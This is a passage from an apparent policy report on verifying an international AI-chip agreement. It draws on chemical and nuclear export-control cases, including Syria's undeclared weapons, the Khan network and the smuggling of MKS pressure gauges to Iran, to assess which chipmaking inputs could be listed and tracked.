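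After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened the country to inspectors. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By late May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations and judged that Syria may have been required to declare at least four of them. They had also found buried barrels containing traces of chemical agents. At another location, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army was investigating.

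The largest find was the cache of undeclared munitions that a team uncovered that same month. Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, put the total at more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with raw ingredients for sarin (The New Arab, *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*). Some of the rockets were of the type Assad's forces had fired at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). By September the OPCW had confirmed that the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

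The OPCW's legal powers hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but Syria got a new government. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June. Even so, Katoub doubts that Syria will ever be able to submit a completely accurate declaration.

Libya followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. It joined the convention in 2004 and declared its stockpile, but after Muammar Gaddafi lost power in 2011, the new authorities found mustard gas and munitions that he had not declared. In both countries, the hidden weapons came to light only after a change of government, which a verification system cannot rely on.

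It is still unclear how Syria obtained its chemicals. In October 2026 Nidal Sheikhani, who directs a centre that documents chemical attacks in the country, said that the old government had set up networks and shell companies in several countries to import precursors and evade monitoring. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), a state news agency article, reports his statement but does not name any of the companies or chemicals. If his account is accurate, those purchases were either missing from the trade reports or recorded under someone else's name.

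### Belgian isopropanol: a legal gap

Sarin's last production step combines a scheduled precursor with isopropanol, an everyday solvent and disinfectant. Isopropanol is unscheduled, so governments do not report their trade in it to the OPCW. EU sanctions did require a licence to export concentrated isopropanol to Syria.

Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian companies shipped 96 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria without a licence. Belgian customs brought a case against them. The public learned of it in April 2018 from the magazine *Knack* and the research group Syrian Archive, which had noticed Belgium's exports in ordinary UN trade statistics. An Antwerp court convicted the companies the following year.

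Nobody has shown that any of this isopropanol went into sarin, and Syrian hospitals and paint makers also needed it. Either way, Belgium and Syria could both have filed complete and accurate declarations under the convention without the shipments ever being visible to the OPCW's analysts.

Syria's sarin also contained hexamine, a stabiliser that, like isopropanol, is unscheduled. Investigators have used it to link the Ghouta attack to government forces. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* reports that inspectors recovered some hexamine in May 2026. Chlorine, which Syrian forces used repeatedly after 2014, is also unscheduled.

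Adding these chemicals would be possible but probably disappointing. Industry uses them in enormous quantities, so a diversion would be a much smaller part of the trade. Suppose that one isopropanol transfer in 10,000 hid a diversion. Even if every diversion produced a mismatch and only 5 per cent of honest transfers did, an inspector would have to investigate about 500 mismatches to find one diversion. The same calculation would count against asking for reports on a fab's nitrogen.

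For goods like these, a licence requirement aimed at one suspect country makes more sense than worldwide reporting. Such a requirement gave the Belgian authorities a law to enforce but did not stop the shipments.

### Diversions that never happened

These cases don't include the governments and companies that decided not to attempt diversion. A firm with a large order for thiodiglycol knows that its government has to report the export and that the buyer's government should report the import. A plant manager knows that inspectors could arrive with 48 hours' notice. Most chemical companies don't want to be involved in a weapons programme, and the reporting rules give them a reason to ask buyers questions that might otherwise lose them a sale.

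Some of what Syria did fits this account. If it bought precursors through shell companies, as Sheikhani said, it was paying for concealment it would not otherwise have needed. It also came to rely on chlorine, which is far less deadly than sarin. But chlorine is cheap, easy to find and easy to deny using, so Syria might have chosen it even without a declaration system. Syria also used sarin again in 2017, after it had supposedly given up its stockpile.

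Eight states have declared a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all of it. That is a very large success for disarmament, but it is similarly ambiguous as evidence for declarations. It mostly shows that declarations work well when a government has decided to give up its weapons, and factors other than the declarations deserve much of the credit for that decision.

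Measuring deterrence would require knowing how many governments would have diverted chemicals without declaration requirements. Most have probably never wanted to. Comparing the years before and after 1997 does not isolate the effect of declarations, because Western export controls had already tightened in the 1980s and the Cold War had ended. Counting the diversions that the OPCW has caught does not measure deterrence either, because the count would be zero both if deterrence were perfect and if the system detected nothing.

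Better evidence would have to come from buyers' records of orders they abandoned, higher prices they paid to middlemen, or inferior substitutes they accepted. Governments rarely release such records. Syria has now given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme. If they include correspondence showing that officials gave up on a scheduled chemical because the seller's government would report the sale, that would be direct evidence that declarations deter diversion.

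## How well have nuclear supplier controls detected diversion?

Nuclear smuggling is better documented than chemical diversion because some smugglers stood trial and some buyers later opened their files. Four cases have enough evidence to compare, with Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran as the buyers, all members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As far as the public record shows, no licence application or end-use statement prompted the investigation in any of them.

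| Case | What the buyer obtained | On a suppliers' list? | Stated end use | What exposed it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | Industrial goods, from which it built nuclear equipment | No, though some of what it built was | The group's rules required no statement | The Gulf War and the inspections that followed | Several years |
| Libya, through the Khan network | Centrifuge parts | Yes | "Used machinery", on a relabelled cargo | American and British intelligence | About two years from the factory's contract |
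| Iran, through Sihai Cheng | Pressure gauges | Yes | Use by companies in China | A US criminal investigation; its first lead is not public | Three years to the first arrest, nearly five to Cheng's |
| Syria | Barite, a mineral that improves radiation shielding | No | Acid filtration, then hospital radiation rooms | Other states' intelligence, after Israel bombed the site | Up to six years |

### Iraq: goods that nobody had listed

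Before 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group controlled only the goods on its trigger list. In a history of the group that the IAEA published in May 2026, the participating governments describe how one member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build items on the list. They do not name the state, but it was clearly Iraq.

The trigger list covered finished centrifuge rotors, for example, but not the general-purpose machine tools that could shape them. The group's rules did not require a company that sold Iraq such a tool to ask what it was for, although the company's own government might have had stricter rules.

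Even the trigger list was slow to cover electromagnetic separation, Iraq's main method of enriching uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the Zangger Committee's record of changes to its version of the list. The committee spelled out equipment for centrifuges in 1984 and for gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method, in 1990. It did not add equipment for electromagnetic separation until April 1994, three years after the Gulf War.

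Baker notes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while the IAEA was inspecting its declared nuclear sites. A list of chip inputs that named only finished lithography machines would leave a similar gap. A state with good engineers could order lasers, lenses and precision stages separately and assemble a machine without buying anything on the list.

### The Khan network: listed goods, outside the system

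Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran a private network that sold the same technology abroad. Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which required Khan to buy or make about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux* from the Royal United Services Institute in London.

Centrifuge parts were on the trigger list, so Khan's network had them made in Malaysia, where the list had little force. In 2001 one of Khan's associates signed a contract with Scomi Precision Engineering, which shipped four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The company later said it had not known that the parts were nuclear or meant for Libya (OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*). Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the suppliers' group.

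In Dubai, somebody relabelled the fourth consignment "used machinery" and transferred it to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. The cargo was not on the ship's manifest, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004). In October 2003, authorities acting on American and British intelligence had the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where investigators found several thousand components (DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*).

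Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, described the network's method in remarks that Dawn quoted. Engineers in one country could design a component, a workshop in a second could make it, and it could pass through a third and a fourth before reaching the customer. No licensing office could see the whole order. Matching exporters' and importers' reports would not have helped much either, because the paperwork was false or missing at several points.

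It is less clear how quickly intelligence agencies found the network. US officials said at the time that they had learned of the cargo in late September 2003 (HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003)). Another press account, OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that in August the CIA was already inside the Scomi factory and satellites were following the containers from Malaysia.

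The CIA's source may have been Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who oversaw production at Scomi. According to some reports, he was working for the agency as early as 2000 or 2001, but Swiss prosecutors say the formal relationship began in 2003. The earlier date would mean that the agency had a source in the network before Scomi had made anything and chose to let production go ahead. If he started in 2003, the factory may have operated for a year or more before anyone in authority knew what it was making.

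The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* reproduces some of the factory's commercial papers, including an invoice that a metal supplier addressed to Tinner at Scomi in June 2002, sixteen months before the seizure. The seller's records therefore named both the factory and the man in charge. But it is normal for a precision-engineering company to order metal, so someone would have needed another reason to look at the order.

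Inspectors later reported that the seizure had missed one container of parts for a more advanced centrifuge, which stayed on board and reached Libya in March 2004, according to the Mail & Guardian. By then Libya had publicly given up its weapons programmes.

The best information came after that decision. Libya informed on its suppliers, and American and British investigators who visited its nuclear plant identified about half a dozen key workshops. In September 2004 police in South Africa raided an engineering company and found the system that would have run an array of 1,000 centrifuges (Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*). Someone in the network had allegedly sent a text message ordering its destruction (Mail & Guardian, 2006).

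South Africa belonged to the suppliers' group, but its membership made no difference while the equipment sat in a workshop, because export controls apply only when someone tries to send goods abroad.

### Sihai Cheng and the pressure gauges

The most instructive case for chip inputs involves pressure transducers, gauges that turn the pressure of a gas into an electrical signal. Operators of enrichment plants use them to measure the gas pressure in a cascade, a group of linked centrifuges. Chipmakers use the same kind of gauge to control the gas in the vacuum chambers where they deposit and etch thin films.

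The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016) reports that fewer than ten companies in the world make suitable gauges, which is why specialists see the gauges as a "chokepoint technology". One of the companies is MKS Instruments of Massachusetts. American exporters need a licence to send the gauges to China and may not send them to Iran at all.

Sihai Cheng, a trader in Shanghai, had been selling parts to an Iranian businessman, Seyed Jamili, since 2005. They included thousands of Chinese-made valves, switches and steel bellows, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*, a summary drawn from court papers. Jamili told Cheng in 2007 that the parts were for a "very big" and "secret" project. In February 2009 he asked for better equipment, pressure gauges from MKS or a British company, Edwards.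 The Iranian customer, Eyvaz, specified the MKS model 722A.

Cheng approached an employee at MKS's sales office in Shanghai. The employee set up two shell companies to pose as the end users. Others in the office put the names of real Chinese customers on the purchase orders they sent to headquarters. Headquarters, unaware of the fraud, used this information to apply for export licences, which the US Commerce Department granted.

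The gauges then went to China, legally as far as anyone in the United States could tell. Cheng inspected them in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone and removed the serial numbers (U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*). He sent them to Tehran in small batches so that MKS would not notice. They were for Kalaye Electric, which ran Iran's centrifuge work and had been blacklisted by the United States in 2007.

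Cheng's guilty plea covered 185 gauges that he sent in 2009. The total from 2009 to 2011 was at least 1,185, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *US v. Cheng* (2017). American customs investigators announced nearly 2,000, but the court and the Justice Department both used the lower figure. The gauges were worth over $1.8 million, or roughly $1,500 each. While the first four shipments were on their way, Iran was secretly building its enrichment plant at Fordow (U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*).

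An expert for Cheng later disputed whether Iran was still pursuing a bomb in those years but agreed that it had probably used the gauges to enrich uranium.

Another case involved the same office's sales manager, Qiang Hu, who was arrested near MKS's headquarters in May 2012. Prosecutors alleged that since 2007 Hu and others had diverted thousands of gauges by shipping them under licences issued to real customers and by getting licences for a front company (U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012)). Hu later pleaded guilty to delivering over $6.5 million worth of gauges to unauthorised customers.

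It is still unclear where most of Hu's gauges ended up. Stewart, Stricker and Albright (2014), in *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran*, thought the gauges had probably gone to nuclear programmes in Iran and elsewhere. But the appeals court found that Hu had played no part in exporting any to Iran, and had not known that others were supplying its nuclear programme.

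British police arrested Cheng when he visited the United Kingdom in February 2014, nearly five years after the first shipment. He received nine years in prison, and Hu received 34 months. The United States dropped its charges against Jamili as part of a prisoner exchange in January 2016 (Export Practitioner's *Chinese National Sent to Prison for Iran Exports* (2016)).

The Justice Department did not say in its announcements what first alerted investigators. One public clue was a set of photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad among centrifuges fitted with MKS gauges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant (U.S. Department of Justice's *Indicted Chinese National Lands At Boston's Logan Airport To Face Federal Prosecution*). They showed that Iran had obtained such gauges but not who had sold them.

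The licensing system appeared to work. The gauges were on the control list, the exporter applied for licences, and each application named an end user in a country with many lawful uses for the gauges. Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012) pointed out that the goods Hu sold left the United States under genuine licences that named the wrong people. A search for earlier refusals would probably have found nothing, because other governments had little reason to refuse an established Chinese manufacturer.

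Detecting the diversion required someone to check with the named customers. A genuine company could have told an official that it had never ordered the extra gauges, and a visitor to a shell company would have found no factory. Both checks cost much less than a criminal investigation across three countries, but they would work less well if the named customer was involved in the scheme.

The case also suggests how easily a buyer could hide chip inputs among other industrial goods. Because the gauges are common in chipmaking, someone who wants them for centrifuges can plausibly claim they are for a chip factory. A state hiding a fab could likewise order them under the pretense of using them in some other vacuum process.

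### Dair Alzour: papers that disagreed

Syria's barite was cheap and not on export control lists, and Syria did not need to smuggle it. The contradictory paperwork for the mineral shows how the IAEA uses purchase records, and how little the agency can establish from them without access to the country.

IAEA inspectors visited Syria in June 2008, nine months after the bombing, and asked it to explain why Syrian organisations had bought or tried to buy pumping equipment, graphite and barite. A reactor of the suspected type needs pumps for cooling water, graphite to slow neutrons, and barite to improve the radiation shielding of the concrete around the core. Syria replied that all of the items were for civilian purposes.

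The agency then asked in letters of June and October 2009 for project documents to support this answer. The IAEA (2010) reported that Syria had not replied by September 2010.

The IAEA had the shipping papers, which contradicted Syria's account of the barite. But in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency concluded only that it "cannot exclude the possibility" that the barite was meant for shielding at nuclear facilities.

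Other evidence did more to support the report's main finding, that the building had very likely been a reactor. The building's dimensions matched those of a North Korean reactor, and pipes had connected it to a river pumping station that could have removed 25 megawatts of heat. Inspectors also found particles of processed uranium at the site, along with graphite particles that were too small to show whether the graphite had been pure enough for a reactor.

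In 2026, Syria's new government told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material and let inspectors see it (Davenport (2026)). The store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them already made into fuel rods. In September, the agency confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction (Al-Monitor (2026)). Rafael Grossi, its director general, said the reactor was nearly complete and of a type that could quickly produce material for weapons (Murphy (2026)).

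The barite papers had therefore pointed in the right direction. But 24 years passed between the first purchases and the confirmation, and nobody traced the uranium through trade records in that time. Uranium is the material the IAEA's accounts exist to track, so missing it was much more serious than missing an unexplained order for a common mineral.

### What inspectors can learn from companies

After the Khan network came to light, the IAEA set up a small team to analyse nuclear trade and began asking companies to report suspicious inquiries voluntarily. These reports can reveal attempted purchases that official records miss. If a company turns down an order without applying for an export licence, there is no export to declare and no licence refusal for its government to share, so the company may be the only one that knows about the attempt.

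An inquiry can also be unusually specific. Jamili's 2009 request named two manufacturers and a model number. If an honest salesperson had received it and reported it, the IAEA could have learned that an Iranian firm wanted gauges suited to centrifuges while Fordow was still secret. The IAEA would then have had good reason to ask Iran what the gauges were for, though the report would not have revealed the plant's location.

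The MKS case also shows where such reporting fails. The employees who received the inquiry also created the shell companies. Their colleagues in Massachusetts had no suspicions to pass on because they saw only false or borrowed customer names. A reporting scheme would need someone outside the sales office, perhaps at headquarters, to compare orders with what each customer could plausibly use.

The IAEA also receives voluntary reports only from companies that cooperate, and it cannot compel a foreign manufacturer to disclose its orders. This would be less of a problem for chip inputs, at least for the most specialised machines, because there are few important suppliers.

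### Higher costs, delays and better leads

The cases offer some evidence that supplier controls make a secret programme slower and more expensive, but it is patchy.

In another scheme, which the press reported in 2010, Iran obtained pressure gauges through Taiwan and China after failing to find them in Russia, Europe and the United States, according to the nuclear analyst David Albright (Taipei Times (2010)). A Swiss manufacturer sold the gauges to a Taiwanese company, which resold them to a Chinese company, which sold them to an industrial firm in Iran (Monterey Institute's *CNS Experts Quoted in AP Story on Iran's Nuclear Imports*).

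Controls may also have left Iran with worse equipment for a time. Jamili had bought Chinese-made parts from Cheng for about four years before asking for higher-quality gauges. How much this mattered is hard to tell, because Iran was running thousands of centrifuges at Natanz by 2007.

The delay in Cheng's case was short, with Jamili making the request in February 2009 and the first gauges leaving in April. The court's figures do not cover any earlier delay while Iran was looking for a corrupt seller. They also do not include what MKS normally charged, so we cannot calculate from them how much extra Iran paid.

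Libya suffered the greatest setback, since it never received a working plant, but export licensing contributed little to that. Intelligence agencies stopped the ship, and by then Libya had been in secret talks about its weapons programmes for six months.

The greatest benefit of controls may be that they force a buyer to involve more people, since an intelligence agency might recruit any added middleman or a prosecutor might charge them. Cheng's scheme took more than five people in three countries, and he and Jamili exchanged over 39,000 chat messages, none of which would have been needed for an open purchase from MKS. The same two men also tried to buy a high-speed video camera for Iran through an agent who claimed to work for the manufacturer's Chinese subsidiary, an attempt that Albright and Stricker reconstructed in *Case Study* from two of the men's e-mails.

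A recruited middleman could sabotage parts as well as inform. Tinner has said he did this to some of Libya's centrifuge parts. The Institute for Science and International Security is sceptical, because he seemed anxious about quality control in March 2002 and his family was making a lot of money from the contract. If his account is true, Libya would have paid for parts that failed.

Some buyers respond to the controls by making the goods themselves. A study of illicit trade by the Institute for Science and International Security (2020) devotes a chapter to states that copied pressure transducers to undercut the controls. A verifier who relied on suppliers' records would want to know early if a state had started making its own pressure transducers or, for chips, lithography machines.

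### Failures in public, successes in secret

Four famous cases are a poor sample of diversion attempts. Suppose secret programmes make 100 attempts to buy controlled goods, and licensing officers refuse 40. Intelligence agencies and police eventually expose 10 of the other 60, and nobody ever learns about the remaining 50.

The public would hear about only the 10 exposed cases. All of them got past the licensing officers, so licensing would seem to have stopped nothing, although it stopped 40 per cent of the attempts. It would also seem that smugglers usually get caught in the end, even though half of all attempts succeeded and stayed secret. Nobody knows the real proportions, but both distortions affect the nuclear record.

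Governments keep most of their refusals confidential. The public evidence is also biased toward schemes involving American goods over those involving Chinese ones. American courts publish detailed judgments, whereas China, through which both sets of gauges passed, has mostly neither prevented nor punished such sales by private traders, according to Iran Watch.

According to the suppliers' own history, governments have refused listed goods to few members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. These are mostly countries that licensing officers already had reason to distrust. By contrast, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran were all treaty members with safeguards agreements, and Cheng's licences did not mention Iran.

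The hidden refusals therefore probably include few cases in which a licensing office was the first to discover a secret programme. The suppliers could help settle the question without naming customers by publishing how many refusals they issue each year and how many led to an investigation.

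## Which chip inputs could be listed, and what do governments already record?

Iraq equipped its nuclear programme partly with unlisted goods, and Sihai Cheng got listed gauges by using ordinary customers as cover. A list of chip inputs could fail in either way, by being so short that a state can build a fab from unlisted goods or so long that the few reports worth reading are hard to find among the innocent ones.

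### Borrowing the older lists' tests

For chip inputs, the main criteria behind the chemical schedules and the nuclear dual-use list would be whether the input has uses other than advanced chips, how large those uses are, how many companies make it, and whether a measurement can distinguish the worrying version from the ordinary one.

"Advanced" here means good enough for AI processors. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Competitive AI chips use roughly the 7 nm generation or newer.

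The answers point to one of three levels of reporting:

- *Unit register.* The seller and the buyer each report every item, with its serial number and address. The nearest precedent is the reporting of individual Schedule 1 transfers.
- *Site reports.* The supplier reports how much it delivered to each site, and the site reports how much it received. This extends the Schedule 2 rule, which covers users as well as producers.
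- *Producer totals.* Producers report their output and their sales to each country, but a fab that uses the good reports nothing, much as under Schedule 3.

No government has adopted the tiers proposed in this table.

| Input | Only for advanced chips? | Other uses | Makers | Possible definition | Proposed tier | Where the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machine | Nearly | Almost none | One, ASML | Light of 13.5 nm | Unit register | Misses fabs that work without EUV |
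| Immersion lithography machine | No | Large: chips for cars, cameras and phones | Two main ones; ASML ships about 90% | Wavelength, lens aperture, alignment accuracy | Unit register | One machine can make both older and newer generations |
| Advanced photoresist | EUV resist nearly; immersion resist no | Small for EUV, large for immersion | A handful, mostly Japanese | Wavelength it works with | Site reports | Current definitions leave out immersion resist |
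| Mask blanks | EUV blanks nearly; others no | Older chips and displays | Two main makers of EUV blanks, both Japanese | Reflective layers of molybdenum and silicon | Site reports | A hidden fab needs very few |
| 300 mm silicon wafers | No | Very large: memory, sensors, phone chips | Five large ones, plus Chinese newcomers | Diameter and flatness | Site reports | Same wafer for AI chips and others |
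| Hydrogen fluoride | No | Very large: refrigerants, aluminium, uranium processing | Many; few at the highest purity | Purity | Producer totals, highest purity only | A state can purify ordinary acid |
| Nitrogen trifluoride, a chamber-cleaning gas | No | Displays and solar panels | Several, mostly in East Asia | Chemical identity | Producer totals | Fabs can switch to other fluorine gases |
| High-bandwidth memory | Nearly | Some supercomputers and network equipment | Three main ones | Data rate per square millimetre | Site reports | Leads to a packaging plant, not a fab |

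### Two kinds of lithography machine

EUV machines come close to passing every test. Immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water, are harder to define, and whether a list covers them can depend on the formula it uses.

The usual formula estimates the smallest feature a machine can print. It multiplies the wavelength of the light by 0.35 and divides by the numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. Machines with a result of 45 nm or less need a licence. The best immersion machines use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, so their result is 50 nm and they don't need one. In October 2023 the United States changed the multiplier in its rules to 0.25, which lowers the result for the same machines to 36 nm. It then added a test of how accurately a machine lines up one layer on top of another.

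Neither version of the formula accounts for the finer features a chipmaker can print by exposing the same layer several times. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without an EUV machine, according to the American Enterprise Institute. SMIC has also tested a machine designed for 28 nm chips for making 7 nm chips. A unit register should therefore cover every immersion machine, whatever generation of chip the buyer says it will make.

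A register of immersion lithography machines would not be large. ASML shipped 129 of them in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that close to 90 went to Chinese buyers. The institute also estimates that one machine could theoretically make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer each year.

A rough calculation suggests that one missing immersion machine could help a secret fab make tens of thousands of AI chips a year. If each wafer needs 40 passes through the machine, it could in theory handle at most 60,000 wafer starts a year. If 12 of the 60 large AI chips on each wafer work, that is 720,000 working chips. A secret fab would make far fewer, because machines break down and the rest of the production line has to keep up. But even a tenth of that output would be 72,000 chips, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster with more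 computing power than 16 H100s.

Immersion machines could also be tracked after delivery, because they need specialised maintenance about every six months. ASML's engineers often do this work on site in China. If each service visit were recorded in the register, the verifier would learn about twice a year whether a machine was still at its declared address.

The American Enterprise Institute wants the United States and its allies to stop this servicing, so that China's existing machines gradually become less useful. This would be a reasonable way to deny supply, but it would also remove the foreign engineers who can see where the machines are. An agreement that relied on detection would work better if the visits continued.

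A state might also buy the parts separately, although assembling any modern lithography machine would be much harder than buying one whole. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. The register should still include a few critical parts, such as light sources and lenses.

### What a fab keeps buying

The UK government's *Dual-Use List* (2025) covers certain resists that work at wavelengths from 15 nm up to, but not including, 193 nm, and others that work between 1 and 15 nm. The second group includes EUV resist, which works at 13.5 nm, but neither group includes resist for immersion machines, which works at exactly 193 nm. A list meant to reveal undeclared fabs would need to raise the 193 nm limit slightly to include this resist, and the change would also bring in reports from a great many ordinary fabs.

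Mask blanks are the glass plates on which a mask maker writes the circuit pattern. EUV blanks have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon that act as a mirror, so they are easy to recognise. But a chip design needs at most a few dozen EUV masks, and each can print thousands of wafers, so a state could stockpile enough blanks for years of secret production before an agreement began. The blanks might also go to a separate mask workshop, so the delivery address might not be the fab's.

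Wafers are probably the most useful consumable to track, even though they fail the first test badly. Every wafer start uses one wafer, and a fab cannot avoid this by changing its recipe. There are also few large suppliers outside China.

The British list controls the know-how for polishing 300 mm wafers so that the surface height varies by no more than 20 nm across each 26 by 8 mm area, but it has no entry for ordinary silicon wafers. A similar flatness limit could define which wafers to list. It would not distinguish wafers for AI chips from wafers for phone chips, but regular deliveries to an address with no declared fab would be suspicious either way.

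Hydrogen fluoride and nitrogen trifluoride are much weaker evidence. Fabs use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean silicon oxide, and nitrogen trifluoride to remove residue from the chambers where they deposit thin films. Chip-grade hydrogen fluoride is far purer than the industrial acid, so listing it only above a minimum purity would exclude most of the trade.

The British list already uses this method for other chip materials. It covers the hydrides of phosphorus, arsenic and antimony, which fabs use to alter silicon's electrical properties, if they are more than 99.999 per cent pure. It also covers several families of deposition chemicals at that purity. But the hydride entry exempts mixtures containing 20 per cent or more of hydrogen or an inert gas, so a buyer who could use gas diluted that much would not need a licence under that entry. The chemical convention exempts weak mixtures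 in much the same way.

High-bandwidth memory goes almost entirely into AI processors and similar chips, and the United States already defines it as memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. However, it is used in packaging plants, which attach it beside finished processors, and not in wafer fabs. Site reports could therefore reveal a secret packaging plant but would give little evidence of where the processors were made. They would also fail to detect a state that made its own memory or designed its chips to use a slower kind.

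### Fab goods already on chemical and nuclear lists

Governments already control several of the things fabs buy, but for reasons unrelated to chips. The Australia Group, an informal group of some forty governments, coordinates its members' export licensing against chemical and biological weapons. Its *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) gives each chemical's status under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so readers can easily see where the list and the convention differ.

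| Good | Use in chipmaking | Where it is listed | What governments record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus oxychloride | Adds phosphorus to silicon | Chemical convention, Schedule 3; Australia Group | Large producers, national trade totals, export licences |
| Arsenic trichloride | Grows some semiconductors other than silicon | Chemical convention, Schedule 2; Australia Group | Larger users and producers, national totals, export licences |
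| Trimethyl phosphite | Adds phosphorus to glass films | Chemical convention, Schedule 3; Australia Group | Large producers, national trade totals, export licences |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etches and cleans silicon oxide | Australia Group only | Export licences |
| Ammonium bifluoride | Etches glass and oxide | Australia Group only | Export licences |
| Chlorine trifluoride | Cleans deposition chambers | Nuclear dual-use list | Export licences |
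| Pressure transducers | Control gas in vacuum chambers | Nuclear dual-use list, within limits | Export licences |
| Bellows-sealed valves and large vacuum pumps | Handle process gases and empty the chambers | Nuclear dual-use list, within limits | Export licences |

A fab's imports of phosphorus oxychloride appear only in two national trade totals, so the OPCW would not learn that the fab exists. Those totals leave out hydrogen fluoride because the convention's schedules do not list it. The Australia Group does list it, because it is a source of the fluorine in sarin.

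The nuclear list overlaps with fab equipment because uranium enrichment and chipmaking both involve corrosive gases at low pressure. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) cover pressure transducers whose sensing parts are made of or protected by materials such as aluminium, nickel or fluorinated plastic. A gauge with a full range below 13 kilopascals, about an eighth of atmospheric pressure, is covered only if it is also accurate to better than 1 per cent. Cheng's customers knew that many of the gauges fabs buy meet this description.

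Other fab goods fall just inside or outside the nuclear entries. The list covers compounds that are more than 60 per cent hafnium by weight, because hafnium is useful for controlling reactors. Fabs deposit hafnium oxide as an insulator inside transistors, often made from hafnium tetrachloride. That compound is only about 56 per cent hafnium, so it needs no licence under this entry.

The list also covers pulsed carbon dioxide lasers with an average power above 500 watts, more than 250 pulses a second and pulses shorter than 200 nanoseconds, because they could help separate uranium isotopes. An EUV machine contains a far more powerful carbon dioxide laser, which fires at 50,000 tin droplets a second to produce EUV light. If sold separately, that laser would probably meet the nuclear list's criteria. A licensing office checking for uranium enrichment might therefore also spot an attempt to buy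 an EUV machine in pieces.

Some entries in these lists contain deliberate exemptions for chipmaking. The nuclear suppliers' 2019 text, which the IAEA circulated, controls certain induction furnaces but exempts those designed for processing semiconductor wafers. The international list for missile technology covers many fluorine compounds but exempts nitrogen trifluoride gas. These exemptions make sense for finding centrifuges and rockets, but a list for finding fabs would have to cover the exempted items.

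The most useful overlap may be in end-use declarations. Licensing offices probably hold many declarations for gauges, valves and pumps that name a chip factory and give its address. An officer looking for centrifuges would be reassured to see a chip factory named as the end user, but a verifier could compare the addresses with a state's list of declared fabs and ask about any that were missing. Some of the missing fabs would turn out to be front companies buying for a nuclear programme, and the IAEA would want to know about those.

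### Licences for machines

The United States keeps the most extensive records on chipmaking goods. IAPS explains that its rules can require a licence because of the item, the buyer or the intended use. The rules also cover some foreign goods made with American technology. For example, a Japanese company might need an American licence to ship a machine to China if it made the machine with American equipment, software or chips.

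The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, answered public comments in its October 2023 rule revision, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. One commenter warned that some Chinese chipmakers might resell all or part of a production line to a company that makes military products. The agency replied that its rules already required permission for such transfers. It added that equipment exporters usually have staff on site and that certain licences require an import certificate from the Chinese government.

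These safeguards would be much less reliable against a state hiding a fab. The government hiding the fab would also issue the import certificate. The suppliers' staff are better witnesses, but they normally work where their employer has a contract, so they would not normally be at a secret site elsewhere in the country. American officials also need the Chinese authorities' permission to inspect sites in China, and Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to buy older ASML machines that it could not have bought under its own name.

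The Netherlands has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019 and now requires licences for advanced immersion machines too. Japan widened its equipment controls in 2023. Both sets of rules were still in force in April 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute called for stricter ones. It argued that allied controls depended too heavily on the chip type or end use the buyer declared, and recommended defining machines by what they can do.

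The Dutch government extended its licensing to the wider group of immersion machines only in September 2024, nearly two years after the American rules of October 2022, and Chinese companies stockpiled in the meantime. China now has several hundred immersion machines, many of which arrived before any government required a licence. A unit register would therefore have to begin with a full inventory, because past licences would leave out much of the existing stock.

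### Yearly permission for Korean fabs in China

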